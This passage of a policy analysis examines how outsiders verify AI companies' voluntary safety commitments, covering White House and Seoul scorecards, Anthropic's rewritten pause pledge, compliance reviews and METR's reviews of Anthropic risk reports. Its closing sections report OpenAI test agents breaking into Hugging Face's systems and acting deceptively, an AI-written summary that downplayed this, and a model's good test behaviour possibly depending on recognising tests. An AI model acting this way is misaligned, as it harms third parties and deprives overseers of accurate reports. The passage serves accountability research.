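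Other companies failed the same test because of their wording. Inflection described restrictions on data and code, but not on weights. Cohere wrote that only employees whose roles required it could access its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools", and the scorers gave it a zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google passed because of a page about protecting its production services. The scorers' note on that page mentions access for necessary personnel but not weights, so, judging by their published reasons, the scorers seem to have held Google and Cohere to different standards.

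Anthropic also got a zero because its policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't link them specifically to the weights. Yet it earned a point on the neighbouring cybersecurity test partly for two-party controls intended to protect the weights, and requiring a second person is arguably a limit on access too.

### What a zero can mean

A zero means that the scorers found no public document that met their criterion, and there are several possible reasons for that.

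Sometimes a company gets a zero for work it hasn't done. The White House text lists self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, among the risks that red-teaming should address. Meta scored zero on covering the listed risks, partly because the scorers found no evidence that it tested for this one. A reporter had already asked Meta about this for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed. A spokesperson said that Meta didn't specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. That answer makes the zero look fair, though the scorers' rules prevented them from using it.

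Meta said it intended to set up a programme to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had done so. The NTSB could have recorded this as an acceptable plan and kept the file open, but a scale of ones and zeros has no category for plans.

The scorers may also have missed or excluded relevant evidence. Amazon scored zero for external red-teaming, with the note "No relevant evidence found", but under a different test the same appendix records that Amazon reported using external red-teaming and left out the results. Amazon's account may not have been detailed enough to pass, but it was relevant evidence. OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats, and the source listed beside the score is an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The headline suggests that OpenAI was at least building a programme to detect such threats, but the scorers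 had ruled out press reports.

Finally, a company may have done the work but have a good reason not to describe it. Unlike the Oversight Board's system, the scale has no category for work that a company claims to have done but hasn't proved.

### Why the security score is the hardest to interpret

A lack of public disclosure is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting, which mostly concerns bug bounties, the payments that companies offer to outsiders who report flaws. Companies have good reason to advertise bounties, because one that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. If the scorers couldn't find one, it probably didn't exist or didn't cover AI. But a company can protect its model weights very well without disclosing anything about it, and its security team may prefer to keep that information private.

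The 16 companies averaged 17% on weight security, with 8 passes out of a possible 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests, Amazon and Google each passed one, and the other eleven companies passed none. The 40 results that were not passes could reflect anything from complete neglect to protection that the company chose not to disclose.

The conference paper gives a second average for weight security, 22.9%, probably because Palantir was scored in two different ways. In the preprint's detailed scores, Palantir passes all three tests by default because, as far as the scorers know, it doesn't develop frontier models. In the summary table, it scores zero. Three extra passes would bring the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. Whichever score is right, Palantir can't both pass and be one of the eleven companies at zero.

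The promise also covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Stability AI got three zeros, although it has openly released the weights of its models. It may still have had something to protect, since a thief could steal a model before its release or one the company never meant to publish. But its zeros are much less worrying than they would be for a company that keeps its most capable model secret.

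### What a one can rest on

Because the commitments were so vaguely worded, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct undermined the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

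A score of one can also conflict with what outsiders have found. OpenAI passed both tests on bug bounties because, according to the scorers, it had expanded its bounty to include problems with its models. They cited OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the programme. But in July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the bounty excluded issues with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have changed its rules in between, or the two assessments may define a model issue differently. The scorers had excluded outside analysis, so they had no reason under their method to look into the conflict.

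A score of one also doesn't show how well a company did something. OpenAI met all three red-teaming criteria, mainly on the basis of its documentation for a model called o1. Transformer repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI could test every model that hastily and still keep its points for testing them.

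Some scores of one have better support. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test on sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. The source is an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that housed the institute, so a government party to the agreements confirmed that they existed, but not what the companies later shared.

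### Three recommendations and an objection

Wang and colleagues recommend making future commitments more precise by stating each one's goal and the evidence that would show completion. These details could go in an appendix if necessary to keep the main text readable. The Oversight Board had reached much the same conclusion about its own recommendations.

They also want commitments that fit the company. It makes little sense to ask a company that builds no models to guard model weights. The White House took this approach in September 2024, when it secured promises to combat image-based sexual abuse and gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to suit their platforms.

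Their last recommendation is to let the public verify what companies did. For instance, a company could publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did about each commitment and whether it changed its behaviour as a result. The scores can't show such a change, because companies also earned points for work that predated their promises. Salesforce signed in 2023 but earned its point on protecting children by taking part in a task force launched in 2019.

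The companies could object that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights without disclosing it has kept its word but still gets a zero. Wang and colleagues reply that it is appropriate to judge the companies by what they disclose, because they made high-profile public promises and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that winning public trust was one of the three stated aims of the commitments.

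This is a good reason to publish the scores and press companies to say more, but not to treat a zero as a broken promise. Apple's score of 13% and OpenAI's 83% don't mean that they kept those shares of their commitments. Still, letting companies judge their own compliance would be worse. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, which is the subject of a different commitment.

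### What the companies said when asked

Asking a company directly can sometimes show whether it failed to keep a commitment or just didn't report its actions publicly. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress in 2024, and all except Inflection replied. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, began writing to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate accord on AI and elections. It asked them to list the specific actions they had taken by 16 January, preferably organized by numbered commitment and with links to public evidence. It then published the correspondence, which opens with Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025).

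Inflection's reply is the most useful for interpreting the scores. The Brennan Center had found no public material from the company about either agreement. When asked, Inflection went through all eight commitments. It said it encrypts its model weights in storage and in transit, and that only authorised personnel who have passed additional background checks can handle them. Wang and colleagues had given it zero on all three weight security tests.

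Inflection's reply arrived 16 days after the scoring cut-off. If the company had published the same text in December, it could plausibly have passed two of the three tests, which would have raised its overall score from 37% to 43% without any change inside the company. The text also revealed little that would help a thief, so security can't have been much of a reason for the company's earlier silence.

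Inflection was also frank that it had no formal watermarking system yet, 18 months after promising to develop one. The scorers had passed it on watermarking because its main models don't produce sound or images. That is a fair reading of the commitment's text, but a reader who saw only the 100% score wouldn't know that the system didn't exist. Inflection also said it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, although external testing was part of the first commitment.

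Google answered each commitment at length but was vague about how it protects model weights. It said it develops and stores its models on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply" its security framework. It didn't say who has access to the weights or how it detects insider threats, and most of that part of the reply describes work with other companies. Google also listed Gemini 1.5 among its most advanced models and mentioned Gemini 1.0 among its other versions. According to the preprint, the scorers had used Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship. Google would probably have pointed out the discrepancy if they had shown it a draft.

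Amazon didn't follow the numbering. The security section of Schrantz's email is mainly about protecting customers' data, and she doesn't mention model weights. She does cite an accredited certification, which means an outside body had checked how Amazon's cloud business manages AI risks. But a certificate for a management system doesn't establish who can copy a model.

The replies leave fewer questions on which a company has said nothing, but they don't verify any of the answers. The Brennan Center told the companies it would assess them from their written responses and material it had already collected. It therefore relied on their word much as the scorers did, but its questions produced statements that someone can now hold the companies to.

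### After the change of administration

After Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, the US government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues note. Schrantz wrote to the Brennan Center eight days after the inauguration and still described Amazon's safety work as "in line with those commitments".

By their terms, the promises last until regulations cover the same issues. But the administration that had undertaken to remind the companies of them had left office, and the text is now in an archived copy of its website. No official was responsible for tracking whether the companies carried on, stopped or quietly did less. By then, nine of the 16 signatories had also signed a newer set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

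## The Seoul commitments of 2024: published frameworks and conditional promises

On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check whether it did. The companies also promised to abandon any model they couldn't make safe enough, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether they keep that promise.

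### What the companies signed

The text has eight numbered paragraphs, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company must assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before it deploys them. It must set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It must also explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close its models come to them. If safeguards can't keep the risk below a threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A separate passage condenses the eight White House commitments, so the seven companies that had never signed those also took on a version of them.

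Paragraph VII requires companies to tell the public how they carry this out, unless publishing the information would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". Companies "should still share" the details they can't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

As written, this exception is narrower than the one that protected Facebook's privacy assessments. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 test, simply having kept the information private helps a company a great deal. Under the Seoul text, companies should disclose even sensitive information if the public benefit is large enough. But each company decides whether it is, and the text doesn't assign anyone to review that decision.

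The clause on trusted actors is a weak form of tiered disclosure, because "should" and "as appropriate" leave a company plenty of room to refuse. It also favours the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. That is South Korea for Samsung and Naver, but none of the original 16 companies has its headquarters in the UK. A company could still choose to treat the UK as a trusted actor, and several have given the UK's AI Security Institute access to models.

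### What outsiders can check

The table below sorts the main promises by the evidence that would settle them.

| Promise | Evidence that would settle it | Who can see that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | The document and its date | Anyone |
| Set thresholds and explain them | The text of the framework | Anyone, though readers may disagree about whether a threshold is clear |
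| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk | The company's published explanation | Anyone; the outsiders can confirm whether it is accurate |
| Share confidential detail with trusted actors | A record of what the company sent | The company and the recipient |
| Assess a model before deploying it | Dated test records | The company and any testers it admits |
| Act when a model reaches a threshold | Test results and internal decisions | The company and any reviewers it admits |
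| Abandon a model if safeguards are inadequate | Internal decisions | The company and any reviewers it admits |

A government could make one of the less visible promises much easier to check by confirming that a company had sent it confidential material, and when, without revealing the contents.

The promise to abandon a model applies only if the risk reaches a threshold and safeguards can't bring it back down. When a company keeps releasing models, outsiders can't tell whether none of them reached a threshold, one did and the safeguards were good enough, or the company went ahead regardless. A company that kept the promise by dropping a model during training might leave no public trace.

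Even the company may not know whether the condition has occurred. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. If its account is accurate, an outside reviewer with every test result could still have been unable to say whether a model had crossed the threshold.

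### Counting frameworks and grading them

By December 2025, METR's public index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed twelve companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

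METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that four companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. Ten of the original 16 had published a framework that METR counted, as had two of the later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. 01.AI and MiniMax had not. An earlier edition of METR's index listed Nvidia among the companies without a framework. METR warns that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it, so the index can be used to answer only the easiest question in the table.

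The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also judged what the frameworks contained. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline it applied, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Even the six companies that had apparently met every component scored no higher than a B-, so the grades must also reflect how good the frameworks were. The group considered every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. It also judged that Meta and xAI fell short, though METR's index lists both as having published frameworks.

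These grades combine whether a company kept its commitment with how good its framework is, and a reader who sees only the letter can't separate the two. A company that published a poor framework on time has failed in a different way from one that published nothing, because outsiders have a text to hold it to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median score of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would still have scored only 54%. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. A company may therefore fulfil the Seoul promise by publishing a framework on time, yet leave outsiders with little to check.

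By July 2026 several companies had rewritten their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described the new versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller, but found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk and several reviewers share its concerns, so the low grades partly reflect a demanding standard. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

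### What the two governments did next

The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records only one update since publication. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline the Midas Project applied, the government added the new signatories but not a list of which companies had published a framework.

The commitments did not require the UK or South Korea to monitor them, and it is unclear whether either government published a follow-up. Either could have produced a basic one from public documents in a few days, since METR and the Midas Project produced theirs without official powers.

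### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. By then, according to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

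Google's disclosures came in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, with no report on safety tests |
| 16 April | A short model card, 22 days after release, with no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | A 17-page version with test results, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them |
| Late June | A longer report, still without the testers' names |
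| 29 August | The names of three outside testers, and confirmation that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model |

The August disclosure followed a protest. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), to the head of Google DeepMind, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Sixty parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne, had signed it when it was published, and the list later grew to 63. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's testers and say when they tested it.

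Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after 25 March, but someone who read only the spokesperson's statement would probably assume that AISI had tested the model before release.

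Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on which paragraph is applied. The text sets a deadline for frameworks but not for reports on individual models, so a model card published after 22 days isn't technically late. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment. Google says it carried one out, and the text asks for outside evaluators only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only that Google violated the spirit of that paragraph.

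Their case is stronger on paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. Reporters asked Google in April whether the UK or US institute had evaluated the model, and it didn't answer. For five months the public had no explanation that named anyone. It would be more natural to expect the explanation at about the time people start using the model. Google could say that the text sets no date and that it did explain eventually, but on that reading a company could never break the promise, because it could always answer later.

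The confidentiality exception is a weak defence for Google here. Naming a government institute as a tester seems unlikely to cause danger or commercial loss, and Google named it in August without apparent harm. The institute knew when it had received the model, so the UK government could have settled that part of the dispute by stating the date.

Other signatories had similar gaps. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a report on it by the time of the letter. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument has some basis in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but this leaves developers to decide which of their models count. PauseAI UK's director said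 the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is in London.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The Gemini dispute at least concerned a text that stayed the same throughout, whereas Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained its pledge to pause.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that its original system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

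Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with promises that depend on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | How capable unreleased models are, at Anthropic and its competitors, and what Anthropic believes about its lead |
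| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can | How well every relevant competitor protects its models |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | The costs and benefits of the safeguard at both companies |

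None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic gives this situation as its main reason for the change, and it may well be the most likely one, since several companies are racing to build similar models.

The old pledge was hard to verify because outsiders needed Anthropic's internal test results. To verify the new pledges, they would also need confidential information from other companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Even a reviewer with access to every Anthropic document would have the same problem.

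### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter remark that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

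Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly, and that some safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND's view that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine the policy's purpose, and it prefers to state openly what it can't promise alone.

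Critics mostly object that the old policy didn't read as conditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists the promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous among many commitments he says Anthropic abandoned. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies. The commenter called the change to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written the condition down if it had applied all along.

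The person who led the rewrite partly concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They note that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But they accept that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

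Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. That bears on the promise's adequacy, but it doesn't change what people reasonably took the promise to be. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is hard, and pausing is hard when competitors press ahead. Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise therefore applies to most of the cases where it would have been needed.

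### What the edit does to a grader

If Anthropic trained a highly capable model without adequate safeguards in 2027, while a careless competitor was a few months behind, it would break the pledge to pause in the 2023 text but would not violate the 2026 text. A reviewer using the current policy would find nothing wrong, while one using the old policy would be enforcing a promise that Anthropic had publicly withdrawn. When Anthropic made the change, it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge before facing the hardest test of it.

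In a smaller case, Anthropic loosened a commitment after missing it. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing, according to its page on the policy's history. The reason is plausible, and the company deserves credit for reporting the miss.

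Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, which makes comparison possible, but it is less helpful in explaining its largest edit, the rewrite of February 2026. The policy's changelog covers that rewrite in two sentences and a link, though it gives a full paragraph to a May 2025 change to the footnote about insiders. The linked post explains the new structure at length but does not use the word "pause". In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives a grader nothing to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the appendix on competitors and was the fifth version in under five months.

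Google, like Anthropic, made its promises depend on other companies. In its framework of February 2025, it had already warned that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

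All four companies remain signatories of the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks they can't control. But the Seoul text allows their "approaches" to all eight paragraphs to evolve, provided they publish an update with their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons on the day its new policy took effect. Read literally, the text lets a company give up the most demanding promise it made in Seoul as long as it explains why.

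## Reviewers inside AI companies: compliance reviews and the audit pledges of 2026

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework and compare it with last year's version, but they can't see whether the staff follow it. In a compliance review, the company lets a reviewer in to check. Homewood and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews. They found no practical guidance on how to carry one out and began writing some. In September 2026 six large companies promised the White House that outsiders would assess their safety controls. How much anyone learns from such an assessment depends heavily on what the company lets the reviewer see and publish.

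### Turning a sentence into something a reviewer can test

Homewood and colleagues use the example of a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", the document in which a company assesses what a model can do. A reviewer could grade the company against that exact wording, with a pass, a fail or something in between. This takes little work, and readers can easily match the grade to the framework. But a company could arguably pass by emailing the report to one friendly professor the night before a launch.

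The reviewer can instead break the sentence into controls, as in the table below. The controls and their numbers are illustrative, and each control draws on a different kind of source in Homewood and colleagues' classification.

| Control | How a reviewer could test it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| The company names at least two outside experts for each report and pays neither of them for other work | Read management's signed statement naming the experts | Structural: how the company intends to govern itself |
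| The experts receive the full report ten working days before the launch decision | Check the dates on the emails | Procedural: the documents and messages that its processes produce |
| A named manager answers every objection in writing before the decision | Interview the manager, and ask the experts whether they got answers | Operational: what people do in practice |
| The report matches the test results | Compare it with the original results and rerun some of the tests | Technical: the models and the systems around them |

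The company with the friendly professor would fail at least the first two controls. A reviewer who read only the signed statement would learn that management says it has a list of experts. The reviewer would need the confidential test results to discover that the experts had read a misleading report. A company could pass all four tests and still ignore the advice, as long as the manager replied to each objection. Whether the company should have to follow the advice is a question for an adequacy review.

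In Homewood and colleagues' design, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review begins, and the reviewer tests a random selection. Random selection makes it harder for the company to prepare only the controls it expects the reviewer to test. But the company still decides which controls can be selected, as Facebook did when PwC assessed its privacy programme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to set their own criteria.

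A third method is to grade how well developed a process is on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, employees might ask for feedback when somebody remembers. At the third, which is often the target, the company writes the process down, follows it every time and measures how well it works. A grade gives the company a better idea of what to improve than a yes or no. But grading takes more work to set up, and Homewood and colleagues conclude that it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the reviewer only has to know whether the company meets one level.

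### From a token review to a thorough one

Homewood and colleagues offer companies three versions of the whole exercise.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and several specialists |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
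| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| What selected outsiders receive, such as governments and large customers | Nothing more | A summary | Detailed results |
| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions, such as a launch, until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
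| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would tell outsiders almost nothing. A company could show an accountant its organisation charts, announce that a review took place, and launch its next model whatever the accountant found. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such a review provides minimal assurance, but they think it may suit a company's first review and that staff may speak more openly if the findings stay private. They note that nuclear power operators review one another's plants in confidence through an international association, and a plant may announce only that it was reviewed. But nuclear plants also answer to government inspectors, so the public doesn't depend on the confidential review alone.

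A company could also publish nothing, or go beyond all three versions with a detailed public report that includes its planned improvements. Publishing a summary is a reasonable compromise as long as the reviewer writes it, because the company might leave out the worst findings.

Homewood and colleagues recommend pairing different kinds of firm because no one kind has all the necessary skills. They rate the big accounting firms highly for reputation and for handling secrets, but say these firms have little or no experience with advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand the models but had never conducted a compliance review.

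A yearly review may also be too slow. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that an annual reviewer would have to decide which version applied to each action. Employees may tidy up their work shortly before a scheduled review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a review triggered by a planned launch could make this habit useful, because careful work matters most then. But such a review could delay the launch, which companies are likely to resist.

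### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported some of its own failures, including tests it completed three days late and filters that were off for contractors. According to Kim (2026), in *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul*, version 3.0 of the company's policy required outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. METR had already started such reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report.

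Two longer reviews by METR followed in 2026. Both were about the model Claude Opus 4.6, and neither was the compliance review that Anthropic had promised. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against people's wishes. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument that it was very unlikely to contribute to one by automating research.

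| | Sabotage review, March 2026 | Automated research review, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The full report, including five passages hidden from the public; a draft of an internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | A private supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey |
| Who paid | METR doesn't say | METR doesn't say |
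| Who could remove text | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication | The same |
| What Anthropic changed | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained | Nothing |
| What METR could not establish | How far the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that they were tests | What was said when Anthropic questioned five staff about their survey answers, since METR saw only summaries |

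METR was able to correct a published claim because it had access to private material. Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic questioned all five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. By May, it had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue, since Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

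METR also saw the survey's wording, which mattered more than the miscount. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Fifteen people could all have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, which would hardly show that the risk was very low. Someone who saw only the headline result in the risk report couldn't have spotted this.

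METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any risky field of science. METR said the private material had helped but was not enough on its own.

METR released two versions of the May review. In the updated version, METR left out the miscount because it expected Anthropic to correct the error, and rated the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. METR thus gave credit for a planned correction, much as the NTSB does when it grades a plan as an acceptable open response. However, METR recommends that readers use the original version and lists the differences between the two.

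### Redactions and private explanations

Readers of Facebook's redacted privacy assessments couldn't tell whether the missing pages mattered. METR could judge this for Anthropic's sabotage report because it read all five hidden passages. It concluded that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. METR also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

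Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has no obvious commercial reason to protect Anthropic's secrets. METR assessed only the redacted passages, not whether Anthropic should have published the other material it shared in private.

METR wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately. METR found the explanation satisfactory and dropped its objection, but the public doesn't know what the explanation was.

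In another case, METR published what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that a basic manual check had found nothing more worrying in those than in the rest. METR lowered the severity of its objection, and readers of the review can judge whether the check is reassuring.

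Anthropic's power to veto publication is the weakest part of these arrangements. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so if the review had never been published, people could have asked why, though they wouldn't have known what METR had found. METR describes the process as a pilot and wants companies to give up the veto and keep only the right to redact sensitive information.

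### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators released it at the same time as OpenAI's own technical report, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), so readers could compare the two accounts.

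The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data they had seen proved too limited. Critics complained that the investigators could answer only a fixed list of questions, which left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

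There were too many records for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI models to analyse them. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided its models free of charge for work that would have cost about $400,000 at its normal prices. The investigators mostly used a model that had played a minor part in the incident. They found one AI-written account of an agent's behaviour substantially misleading because it did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Checking with a second AI model did not correct this, as its output suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern.

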